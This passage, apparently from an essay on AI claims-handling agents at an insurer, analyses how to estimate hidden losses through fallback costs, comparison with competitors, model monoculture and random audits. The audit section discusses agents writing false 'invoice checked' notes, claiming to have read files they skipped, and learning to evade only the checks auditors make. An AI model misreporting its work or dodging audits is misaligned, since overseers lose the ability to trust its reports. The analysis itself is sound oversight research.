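The answer also depends on how far ahead the board looks. Over 24 months, going back would bring an average of just 27.5, because rebuilding takes half of that time, so the tolerated loss would be 72.5. Keeping the agents at work while the trainees learn doesn't help much. If the agents deliver 35 a month and the trainees cost 10, the insurer gets 25 instead of 20 during the first year, which raises the 60-month average from 47 to 48.

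### When people refuse to work without AI

The obvious way to update the 70 is to have people do some of today's work without AI and compare the results. METR ran such a trial with software developers in early 2025, and they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In February, METR (2026) explained that its attempt to repeat the trial had gone badly.

The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

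METR thinks its study probably understated the real savings, because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another submitted tasks but completed none of the ones they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed, though it attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

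If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose they have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours each and the other 40 to 2 hours each, saving 38 percent of the total time. If the developers hold back 30 of those 40, the experiment covers only 70 tasks and finds a saving of 20 percent. This assumes that developers know roughly which tasks gain the most from AI, even if they misjudge the average gain.

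A bias in this direction would make the insurer's human handlers look too good compared with the agents, so the insurer would stop using the agents too early. That holds only for time saved, however. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, and a comparison of hours doesn't measure quality.

METR expects the problem to get worse as AI improves. When few people rely on a tool, almost anyone will agree to work without it for a while. As more people rely on it, the volunteers for the no-AI group are increasingly those who gain little from AI. Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI agents, so the time those tasks would take by hand is a poor guide to what the developers would do without the agents.

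METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, and experiments that give everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the experiment would be worse at detecting small effects.

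An insurer has one advantage over METR: it doesn't need volunteers. It can assign claims to its handlers at random, and they can't hold back the tedious ones, though they can still work slowly or resign.

### How fast do organizations forget?

METR's developers could still program by hand, even if they hated it. The insurer has mostly lost the people who could do the work, and economists have measured what happens to a firm's productivity in roughly that situation. They use a simple formula for the firm's stock of experience E in month t:

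E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + output in the previous month

Here δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, a ship the firm built ten years ago counts as much as one it built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the formula in a 1990 study of American shipyards during the Second World War. They estimated δ by comparing how well a yard's older and recent output explained its current productivity. Their estimate was about 0.75, which would leave a yard with 3 percent of its experience after a year without production.

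Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, had better data for this purpose, the labor hours for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Forgetting is hard to detect when a factory produces at a steady rate, because a firm that learns fast and forgets a little looks like one that learns slowly. But Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labor hours per plane fell until the 112th, which took about a sixth as many as the first, and then rose again. A model without forgetting can't explain the rise, because Lockheed's total experience was still growing.

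Benkard considered other explanations for the rise in hours per plane. A strike in 1977 came when Lockheed was already building few planes. If the rise had come from keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane would have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage accounts for part of the rise, since only about 70 percent of the experience carried over between versions. Lockheed might also have built fewer planes because each one took more hours, so Benkard used outside influences on demand, such as oil prices and world income, to separate cause from effect. The resulting estimate of δ is 0.96, which leaves 61 percent of a firm's experience after a year.

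At that rate, experience halves in about 17 months. Benkard also estimates that doubling a firm's experience cuts the hours per plane by 35 to 40 percent, so losing half its experience would raise the hours by 54 to 67 percent. After the insurer's three years, 23 percent of the experience would remain, and a plane would take about two and a half to three times as many hours as before.

The wartime estimate now looks too pessimistic. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records and found much slower forgetting than earlier research had reported. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had also questioned how much they learned. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker grew as the yard added machinery and quality fell, measured by how likely a ship was to develop fractures that endangered its crew.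 Researchers who count only ships and hours can mistake cutting corners for learning.

These rates don't transfer directly to claims handling. Lockheed kept building planes during those years, while the insurer dismissed most of a department at once. On the other hand, a new claims handler can probably learn the job faster than a new aircraft assembler, for whom a single task may last four weeks. Benkard's explanation of the loss carries over best, and it implies that a company can lose much of its knowledge even if no individual forgets anything. He attributes much of the loss to layoffs and turnover, made worse by union rules under which one job opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar positions.

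This kind of forgetting probably affects the rebuilding period more than the period after it. A new department can build up experience again, so a long gap may add months at 20 but leave the eventual 60 almost unchanged.

### Do the people who stay lose their skill?

The insurer might hope to rebuild around its remaining adjusters, provided they can still settle a claim unaided. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

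*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

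Examinations with AI in those later months found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That was about 3 points higher than the rate for unassisted doctors at the time, so the AI seemed to help. It was also about 3 points lower than the same centers' rate before AI, though that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group were already used to it. This bias is the opposite of METR's. An insurer that compared its agents with adjusters who had grown dependent on them would undervalue a fallback that practice could restore, and would therefore tolerate larger losses.

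But the 25.3 percent is also a reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, assisted examinations should have beaten the old rate, so something else may have lowered both figures. It could be workload, since the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent on the inspection, which affects how much they find. And the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found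 per examination did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as generating a hypothesis, and a Norwegian trial has since tested something close to it. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before AI, with AI, and after losing access to it. For the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it, which was no different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for the patients. Neither group showed a significant loss or gain of skill.

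The trial could have missed a modest decline, and a few of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. But its results might be compatible with the Polish study's, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less vigilant while they have AI and recover once it is gone. Results from Japan are also evidence against lasting damage. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years following a center that had AI in half its examination rooms, and found no decline in the rooms without it. However, natural improvement during that time could have hidden a small loss.

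On this evidence, skilled people who keep practicing don't seem to lose much skill for long. This is only limited reassurance for the insurer, because all these doctors kept examining patients themselves while the AI marked suspicious spots on the screen. An adjuster who only reviews files that agents have already settled gets much less practice.

### What rebuilding has cost

Lockheed's records also cover a period of rebuilding. Demand for airliners fell in the mid-1970s, and Lockheed cut production. When orders recovered, it had to train new people, and newspapers at the time reported that it had great difficulty raising output after 1978. For about two years after the shorter version of the TriStar went into production, each plane of that type took more labor than the last, even though Lockheed was building them faster. Hours per plane did not peak again until March 1980. An insurer that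 expects steady improvement from the first month of rebuilding may therefore be disappointed, because a department that hires quickly keeps diluting its experience.

Benkard's figures don't separate the cost of this episode from Lockheed's other troubles, which ended in a loss of several billion dollars on the whole program. British submarines give a better idea of the cost. Submarine designers and builders lose their skills unless they take deliberate steps to keep them, as the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) warned, and Britain had let its design skills run down before it began the Astute class. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*, the government slowed the Astute program partly to avoid losing skills again. That added £200 million to the forecast cost in 2011 and delayed the submarines by an average of 28 months.

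Britain paid the £200 million to keep a capacity rather than restore one. The decision also reflected a wish to save money in the short term, so the figure is not the price of the skills alone. Still, the government accepted later submarines and a higher bill rather than leave a shipyard with nothing to build. An insurer that assumes its idle fallback costs nothing to keep is making a very different judgment.

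### Ways to keep the estimate current

Several doctors who responded to the Polish study recommended regular practice without AI. A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposes scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over the spotting, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails.

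The insurer could do the same with a timed drill. For two weeks each quarter, it would send a random batch of new claims to people who have no access to the agents, check their payments against garage invoices, and compare the results with the agents'. This would replace a three-year-old figure with a current one, but the new figure could be too high or too low. People who are out of practice will do worse in the first week than they would after two months. If the Norwegian results are a guide, a short drill measures the habits of people who still rely on AI, so a longer drill would better estimate how they would do after a permanent return to working without it.

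A drill can also overstate the fallback's value. The insurer's remaining adjusters are its best, and they may work unusually hard if they know the board is watching. Suppose their results, scaled up to a full department, come to 80 a month, while ordinary recruits would manage only 60. The drill would then overvalue the rebuilt department by 20 a month. It also wouldn't show how long rebuilding takes.

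To learn that, the insurer would have to rebuild some of its human capacity. It could hire six people with no claims experience, train them, and record how many months pass before their payments are as accurate as the adjusters'. This would measure the rebuilding period, but the figures would probably be optimistic, because there wouldn't be enough experienced adjusters to sit beside each recruit if the insurer had to train 300. A permanent human line would supply such figures continuously, but the insurer would have to keep paying for it.

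The insurer could more cheaply ask a claims-handling company what it would charge to take over the work and how soon it could start. A firm offer covers recruiting and delay as well as wages, so it estimates the price of leaving better than a drill does. But the insurer also needs to know how well the company would handle claims. If a quotation implies a fallback worth 65 a month, but the company's staff would overpay claims by 15 a month more than the insurer assumed, the fallback is worth 50. The insurer would have trouble noticing this in advance for the same reason it has trouble noticing overpayments by its own agents.

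The company might also use AI agents itself, perhaps built on the same model. Its quotation would then reflect the cost of changing suppliers rather than the cost of working without AI. The insurer can ask for a contract that specifies human handlers, but it will get fewer offers as fewer companies employ them. The price quoted to one insurer may also not hold when many need handlers at once. If a fault in a widely used model sent many insurers looking for human handlers in the same month, the price would rise.

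An even cheaper check is a fixed set of old claims whose correct payments the insurer already knows. Each year's new handlers could work through the same hundred files, which would show whether the people the insurer can hire are getting better or worse at the job. As with METR's idea of giving everyone fixed tasks, nobody could hold back the unpleasant ones. But the old files will slowly stop resembling new claims, and the insurer has to keep the answers from the people it tests.

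The insurer doesn't always need a precise figure. Suppose it estimates from these methods that going back would bring between 40 and 55 a month, after the costs of rebuilding. The tolerated loss is then between 45 and 60. If the insurer has good evidence that the agents are costing it 20 a month, it should keep them, and if they are costing it 80, it should go back, wherever in that range the tolerated loss lies. A longer drill or a larger trial group is worth paying for mainly when the estimated loss falls between 45 and 60, or when the estimate is so rough that the true loss could fall there.

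## Can comparison with other firms reveal the loss?

An insurer that trusts neither its own reports nor its estimate of the fallback can still compare its payouts with those of its competitors. Payouts are harder to misstate than case notes. If five insurers of the same size cover similar drivers and one pays out far more than the others, something is probably wrong at that insurer, even if each of its files looks correct.

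### Yardstick competition

Regulators use comparison with other firms to set prices for firms that have no competitors. Suppose a region's only water company may charge exactly what its service costs. If it cuts its costs by 10, the regulator cuts its price by 10, so the company gains nothing. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms instead. In the simplest version, the price is the average cost of all the other firms. A company that cuts its costs by 10 then keeps the 10, because its own costs don't affect its price. It will spend up to 10 to save 10, which is also the right amount for society. The regulator needs to see the firms' accounts but doesn't need to know how to run a water company.

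The firms don't have to be identical if the regulator can observe the differences and adjust for them. Shleifer compared the scheme to the way Medicare, the American public health insurance program, had begun to pay hospitals a set rate for each group of diagnoses. Differences the regulator can't observe are more of a problem, because a hospital could do well by admitting the milder cases within a group, and an insurer with mostly rural drivers may look better run than one in a city with many thefts.

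Comparison can also improve a contract. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström explains that other agents' performance is useful when the principal can learn from it about outside factors that affected this agent. Using it this way is called relative performance evaluation. If a hailstorm hits a region and one insurer's profit falls by 20, and its competitors' profits also fall by 20, the storm is probably to blame, and the claims director shouldn't lose a bonus over it. Holmström had already shown in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) that competition between agents helps here only through the information it gives the principal.

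### Why a common loss drops out

Write insurer i's monthly result, taken from its bank records, as

yᵢ = m − c − hᵢ + eᵢ

Here m is what every insurer would get with perfectly faithful agents, and it falls in a month of hailstorms or expensive spare parts. The hidden loss that all insurers share is c, and hᵢ is the hidden loss specific to insurer i. The last term, eᵢ, is noise, such as an unlucky run of large claims. Subtracting the industry average (marked with a bar) gives

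yᵢ − ȳ = −(hᵢ − h̄) + (eᵢ − ē)

The comparison was meant to remove m, but it also removes c, because a loss that hits every insurer equally has the same arithmetic effect as hail.

Suppose m is 100 and five insurers, A to E, each use a different system. The hidden loss common to all of them, c, is 10, and their specific hidden losses are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 40. Then suppose all five use E's system, so that c is 50 and the specific losses are zero. The noise is the same in both cases.

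| Insurer | Different systems | Against average | One system | Against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | +11 | 51 | +1 |
| B | 85 | +7 | 49 | −1 |
| C | 85 | +7 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 83 | +5 | 52 | +2 |
| E | 48 | −30 | 48 | −2 |

If the firms use different systems, E is 30 below the average of all five and 37.5 below the average of the other four, so either comparison shows most of its true loss of 50. If all five use the same system, E loses just as much but looks normal, and D might even be recognized for good claims handling.

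E's board can see the 48, and it believes that human handlers would bring 65 after the switching cost. It would switch if it knew that m was 100. But 48 also fits a terrible year in which m fell to 50 and the agents lost nothing. In that case, human handlers would have had to pay for the same hail, so the fallback would be worth 15 and E should keep its agents. Competitors' results should show which happened, but they are misleading when everyone uses one system, because four competitors at around 50 make a bad year look more likely.

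More insurers or more months of the same data wouldn't help E work out how much of a bad result is due to hail, because the results depend on m and c only through m − c. This is an application of Holmström's informativeness principle, that an additional signal is valuable only if it adds information about what the agent did. Once E knows its own result, the results of other insurers with the same agents mostly help it separate noise from m − c.

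The same arithmetic can weaken executives' incentive to look for the loss. If E's executives earn a bonus for beating the industry average, a common loss doesn't reduce their bonus, however large it is.

Economists have worried more about firms that defeat a yardstick on purpose. Chong and Huet (2006) model two regulated firms that can collude to defeat the yardstick, and find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. Insurers that share a system raise each other's yardstick without colluding, and rewarding them for telling the truth wouldn't help, because none of them knows the truth.

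### Who pays for a common loss?

Suppose a regulator sets the price for each of five insurers at the average cost of the other four. Claims and their handling would cost each insurer 300 a month with faithful agents and 330 with human handlers, but they cost 350 with the actual agents. Since all five have the same agents, the price is 350 and each insurer breaks even. Their customers together pay 250 a month more than they would if the agents were faithful.

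An insurer that went back to human handlers would save 20, or 15 after the switching cost, and keep all of it. So Shleifer's rule still rewards the right decision, but an insurer will make that decision only if it suspects the loss. An insurer that breaks even like everyone else has less reason to suspect a loss than one that is losing money.

Ordinary competition probably has a similar effect. If every insurer has the same inflated costs, none can undercut the others for long, and premiums rise to cover them. The loss then falls mostly on policyholders, who are even less likely than the insurers to notice it.

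### How alike are the systems that firms use?

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how sensible choices by individual firms can lead to it. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would often get its own first choice, because the other firm would have hired someone else.

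Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both do worse by using an algorithm more accurate than their own judgment than if neither used it, even though each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. Such an algorithm exists whenever two conditions hold, and several common models of ranking satisfy both. The result doesn't require an unexpected shock or any fault in the algorithm beyond ordinary error.

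How much harm this does is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The harm in hiring comes from two firms wanting the same person, whereas insurers don't compete to pay the same claim. But like the hiring firms, each insurer has good reason to buy the best system available, even if that leaves no insurer with a different system for comparison.

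Firms in some industries have a reason to make different choices even when they use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so they wouldn't all pursue the top-ranked one. But an insurer gains nothing by valuing a dented door differently from its competitors.

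Buying from different developers helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Across another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

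Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Two insurers could therefore choose different suppliers to be safe and still have nearly the same system.

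Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked its interviewees at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably weak, and all the firms were filling the same job, so shared mistakes don't account for the whole difference.

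These models are now old, but developers still have a reason to converge. Although competition can push them to make their models different, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common benchmark can lead them to invest in the same capabilities.

The AI market is concentrated but not a monopoly. Ramp, a payments company, tracks which AI suppliers its American business customers pay. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic in October, 40.6 percent OpenAI, and 6.3 percent SpaceXAI. Only 56.8 percent paid for any AI at all, so at least half of the paying firms must buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. These figures leave out free tools and AI built into other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

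Surveys of financial firms also show many firms using models from the same few suppliers. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 percent of the firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. In Britain, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 percent of the supplier relationships that firms listed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), up from 44 percent in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the surveys may differ in who answered and what they were asked, which may account for part of the rise.

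Insurers seem to depend on suppliers at least as much as other firms do. The European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). It found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, though most are still trying it out. They rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on existing models.

None of these figures measures which models insurers use to settle claims, and that market could be more or less concentrated. If it resembles the rest, insurers are somewhere between the two halves of the table. Comparing OpenAI's customers with Anthropic's could reveal a loss that only one of the two models causes. It would miss losses that both cause, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that these could be substantial.

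### When a regulator loses its comparators

When the government privatized the water industry in England and Wales in 1989, there were 39 companies, nearly all of them local monopolies. The regulator, Ofwat, has set their prices partly by comparing their costs. Mergers have since left Ofwat with fewer than 20 companies to compare.

British law treats the loss of a company for comparison as a harm in its own right. When two large water companies want to merge, the competition authority has to consider whether Ofwat, the water regulator, could still make good comparisons. In 1996, Wessex Water and Severn Trent each tried to buy South West Water, and the government blocked both bids, largely for this reason. In 2007, the authority let South East Water and Mid Kent Water merge but required a price cut to compensate customers for the lost comparison.

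Ofwat can partly make up for a company lost to a merger by using several years of data from each of the others. Extra years wouldn't help with insurers that share one system, because the common loss is in every year's figures. A merger is also public and a regulator can review it beforehand, whereas twenty insurers can all choose the same supplier without any review, and there will still be twenty sets of accounts to compare.

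### Comparisons that remain possible

Insurers that still use human handlers don't have the common loss. Suppose E and another insurer, F, both received 70 a month with human handlers. E then adopts agents and falls to 50, while F stays at 70, so the agents have made E 20 a month worse off. If hail costs both insurers 40, they fall to 10 and 30, and the gap is still 20. E can calculate this gap without knowing m, and it is the figure E needs to decide whether to leave. The gap is less than the full loss of 50, because faithful agents would have brought E 30 more than human handlers. If the full loss were only 25, E would be 5 ahead of F and would see no sign of a problem.

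However, late adopters are rarely typical firms. They may be small, or they may have waited because they expected little from AI, so comparing changes over time is safer than comparing levels. The adopters' mistakes can also affect late adopters' costs. If E's agents send so many cars to an expensive repair chain that garages everywhere raise their prices, F pays more too, and the gap between the firms understates the damage. F's handlers may also be quietly using AI.

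This comparison is possible only until the last comparable insurer adopts agents. There is still time to make it. Lewis Silkin reports that 80 percent of respondents to the British survey had deployed AI agents, but fewer than 10 percent allowed or expected to allow them to do things like approve customer outcomes or initiate payments. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* calls for research on natural experiments in which an industry moves toward or away from monoculture. Claims handling could provide one if somebody collects the late adopters' figures before they adopt agents.

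Comparison can also reveal part of the loss when firms update a shared model at different times. Suppose every insurer loses 50 a month with the old version and 30 with the new one. If A updates in March and the others wait until June, A's result rises from 50 to 70 while theirs stay at 50, which reveals the improvement of 20. The comparison never reveals the 30 lost under both versions, and by July every insurer is using the new version, so their results no longer differ.

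Adding up the changes from one version to the next would show how far the loss has drifted since the first version, but not how large it was in that version. The errors also accumulate. If they are independent and each comparison has a standard error of 3, the total after nine updates has a standard error of 9.

The supplier may not allow even those three months. Members of the AI Consortium, a British forum of regulators and firms, discussed how little control firms have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An insurer could ask for a contract that lets it delay an update. Better still, a group of insurers could ask the supplier to update them in random order.

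Many firms change suppliers, which creates similar comparisons. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers quadrupled in a year. These comparisons show how two suppliers differ, and they are possible as long as firms keep switching.

An insurer can also use its own records from before it adopted agents. It needs no cooperation from competitors to do this, but the records go out of date as cars, repair prices and the weather change. Suppose m changes at random, with a standard deviation of 8 after one year and 8√n after n years. E's fall from 70 to 50 would then lie outside the 95 percent range of ordinary variation for only about a year and a half. Adjusting for repair prices would extend that period, unless the price index is based on what insurers pay, because overpayments would then raise the index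 and appear justified.

Insurers can also set up the same model in different ways. If only A forbids its agents to pay claims without a garage invoice, A might receive 60 a month while the others receive 50. The invoice rule then appears to be worth 10 a month, but a cautious insurer like A may also be better run in other ways. E could find out whether the rule makes the difference by applying it to a random half of its own claims.

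Such differences can last for years, but they shrink as insurers copy the best setup or accept the supplier's standard one. They also reveal only the losses that a setting can change. If the model misreads a clause about neck injuries under every setup, the resulting loss stays in c. Even with the best results in the industry, A would still be losing 40 a month, more than the 35 it should tolerate.

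## How tightly can random audits limit the loss?

An audit can reveal a loss that every insurer shares, because it compares a payment with the garage's invoice, not with what other insurers paid. But the insurer can't afford to audit every claim, so it has to decide which ones to check and what the results imply about the rest.

Audits can deter an agent from misreporting, and they can also show the principal how much it is losing. Deterrence depends on the share of reports the principal audits, while the precision of the loss estimate depends mostly on how many it audits. An insurer that audits 300 of its 10,000 claims a month has a 3 percent chance of checking any given false report. If it audited 300 of a million claims, that chance would fall to 0.03 percent, but the insurer could still estimate how often faults occur about as precisely as before.

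### Why check at random?

Economists study deterrence by audit as costly state verification, in which one side knows the outcome and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor in a firm whose profits only insiders can see. If each report must either always or never lead to an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed amount, and auditors check its books only when it says it can't pay. Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than this fixed rule.

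Suppose a firm owes 100 and has earned either 150 or 50. If it reports 50, the lender takes the 50, and if an audit proves the report false, the lender takes everything. A firm that earned 150 keeps 50 if it reports honestly. If it reports 50, it keeps 100 unless it is audited, in which case it keeps nothing. If the lender audits reports of 50 with probability p, lying earns the firm 100 × (1 − p) on average, so the firm has no reason to lie once p reaches one half. Auditing every report of 50 would also prevent lying, but it would cost the lender twice as much.

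More generally, let g be the gain from misreporting if nobody checks, and P the penalty if somebody does, both compared with honest reporting. Misreporting doesn't pay if

(1 − p) × g − p × P ≤ 0, which is the same as p ≥ g / (g + P).

In the loan example, g and P are both 50. If the lender could also seize the owner's house, worth 400, P would be 450 and the lender would need to audit only one low report in ten. Townsend notes that with severe enough penalties the audit probability could fall almost to zero.

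*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) assumes, more realistically, that an agent can't pay more than it owns. Random audits are still usually best, and the principal should audit low reports most often. It should also reward agents when an audit confirms their reports. Suppose the lender needs an average of only 25 from firms that earned 50. If it charges them a flat 25, a lying firm keeps 125 when it isn't audited, so the lender has to audit 60 percent of low reports. If it instead charges 50 and refunds it all when an audit confirms the report, it still collects 25 on average but has to audit only half of them. Random audits with rewards for honesty remain the best policy in quite general settings, including insurance.

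All this requires the principal to stick to its announced audit rate. Border and Sobel point out that it will be tempted not to. If the scheme works, everyone reports honestly, so the principal already knows what each audit will find and has to pay a refund on top of the cost of the audit. Commitment also matters when checking auditors. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), when an auditor has stronger incentives, a stakeholder who can commit checks more, while one who can't checks less.

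Cheaper audits may reduce honesty if the principal stops auditing agents it has come to trust. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) models an administrator who funds agencies, some of which always deliver while others, the opportunists, deliver only when it suits them. In the model, if 30 percent of agencies are reliable and an inspection costs 40 percent of what is at stake, the opportunists deliver 29 percent of the time. If the cost falls to 20 percent, they deliver 11 percent of the time. When inspections are cheaper, the administrator needs more confidence in an agency before it stops inspecting. A clean inspection must therefore be stronger evidence of reliability, which requires that fewer opportunists pass. The administrator still gains because it spends less on inspections and funds fewer opportunists indefinitely.

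### What can an AI agent lose?

The insurer's agents own nothing, so if they can lose only what they own, P is zero and g / (g + P) is 1. The insurer would then have to audit every claim. To audit fewer, it would need some other penalty.

The insurer could also penalize false notes in training. Suppose a false "invoice checked" scores 1 point for speed if it goes undetected and −99 if an audit catches it. Auditing one claim in a hundred would then make honesty score as well on average. The agent doesn't need to own anything, and the insurer could just as easily set the penalty at 9,999. But an agent has to receive a penalty to learn from it. If 1 percent of the 10,000 monthly claims have false notes and the auditors check 1 percent of claims, they will find about one false note a month. The agents may also learn to avoid only the false statements that auditors catch. Retraining changes only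 what an agent does afterwards, so it deters the present agent only if that agent expects to be retrained and has some reason to avoid it.

The threat of replacement may be weak even for an agent that wants to keep running, since suppliers regularly replace their models anyway.

The supplier, however, does have money to lose. Suppose it earns a commission of $50 on each car that its agents send to a repair chain. If the contract makes it give up the commission and pay another $4,950 for every such car the auditors find, auditing a random 1 percent of claims removes the expected profit. The penalty deters diversion that the supplier knows about and, although it can't deter an overpayment that nobody intended, gives the supplier a reason to look for one.

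Random audits can use rewards instead of penalties. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, considers a customer who pays an AI service to write code and can't see which model it used. In one example, careful work costs the service 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and an inspection costs 1. If the customer inspects every job and pays 1 for good work, she has nothing left. If she instead inspects one job in a hundred and pays 100 when it passes, the service still earns 1 on average for careful work, and she keeps 0.99. Inspecting one job in a thousand and paying 1,000 would leave her slightly more, so there is no best contract unless something limits the reward. One restriction in the paper that makes a best contract possible is that inspected work never earns more than uninspected work. A real supplier might also doubt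 that the customer would pay the 1,000.

The insurer also doesn't know g. A thief gains money, but it wasn't clear what the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested gained by claiming to have read files they had skipped. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the deterrence condition to AI agents and includes the effort of producing each report. If honest reports take more effort than false ones, deterring false reports requires more auditing. (The paper's final inequality reverses the sign of this difference, but its payoffs imply this result.) An agent can write "invoice checked" without doing the work of checking the invoice, so false reports probably take less effort.

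The paper also recommends rejecting proposals that nobody can verify. An insurer that refuses to pay without an invoice directly from the garage reduces the gain from a false note, so it needs fewer audits. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that a principal who can check only a few agents should combine targeted random audits with allocations that differ from its ideal ones. For example, the insurer might underpay some claims to make exaggeration less worthwhile.

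Because both g and P are so uncertain for the agents themselves, the insurer would be unwise to rely on deterrence. It can still use audits to estimate its loss, whether or not the agents respond to incentives.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditors check 300 random claims and find nothing wrong. If a share q of all claims were faulty and audits never missed a fault, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is 5 percent when q is about 1 percent, so a higher fault rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. For n audits,

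(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: if n random audits find no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. One fault among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

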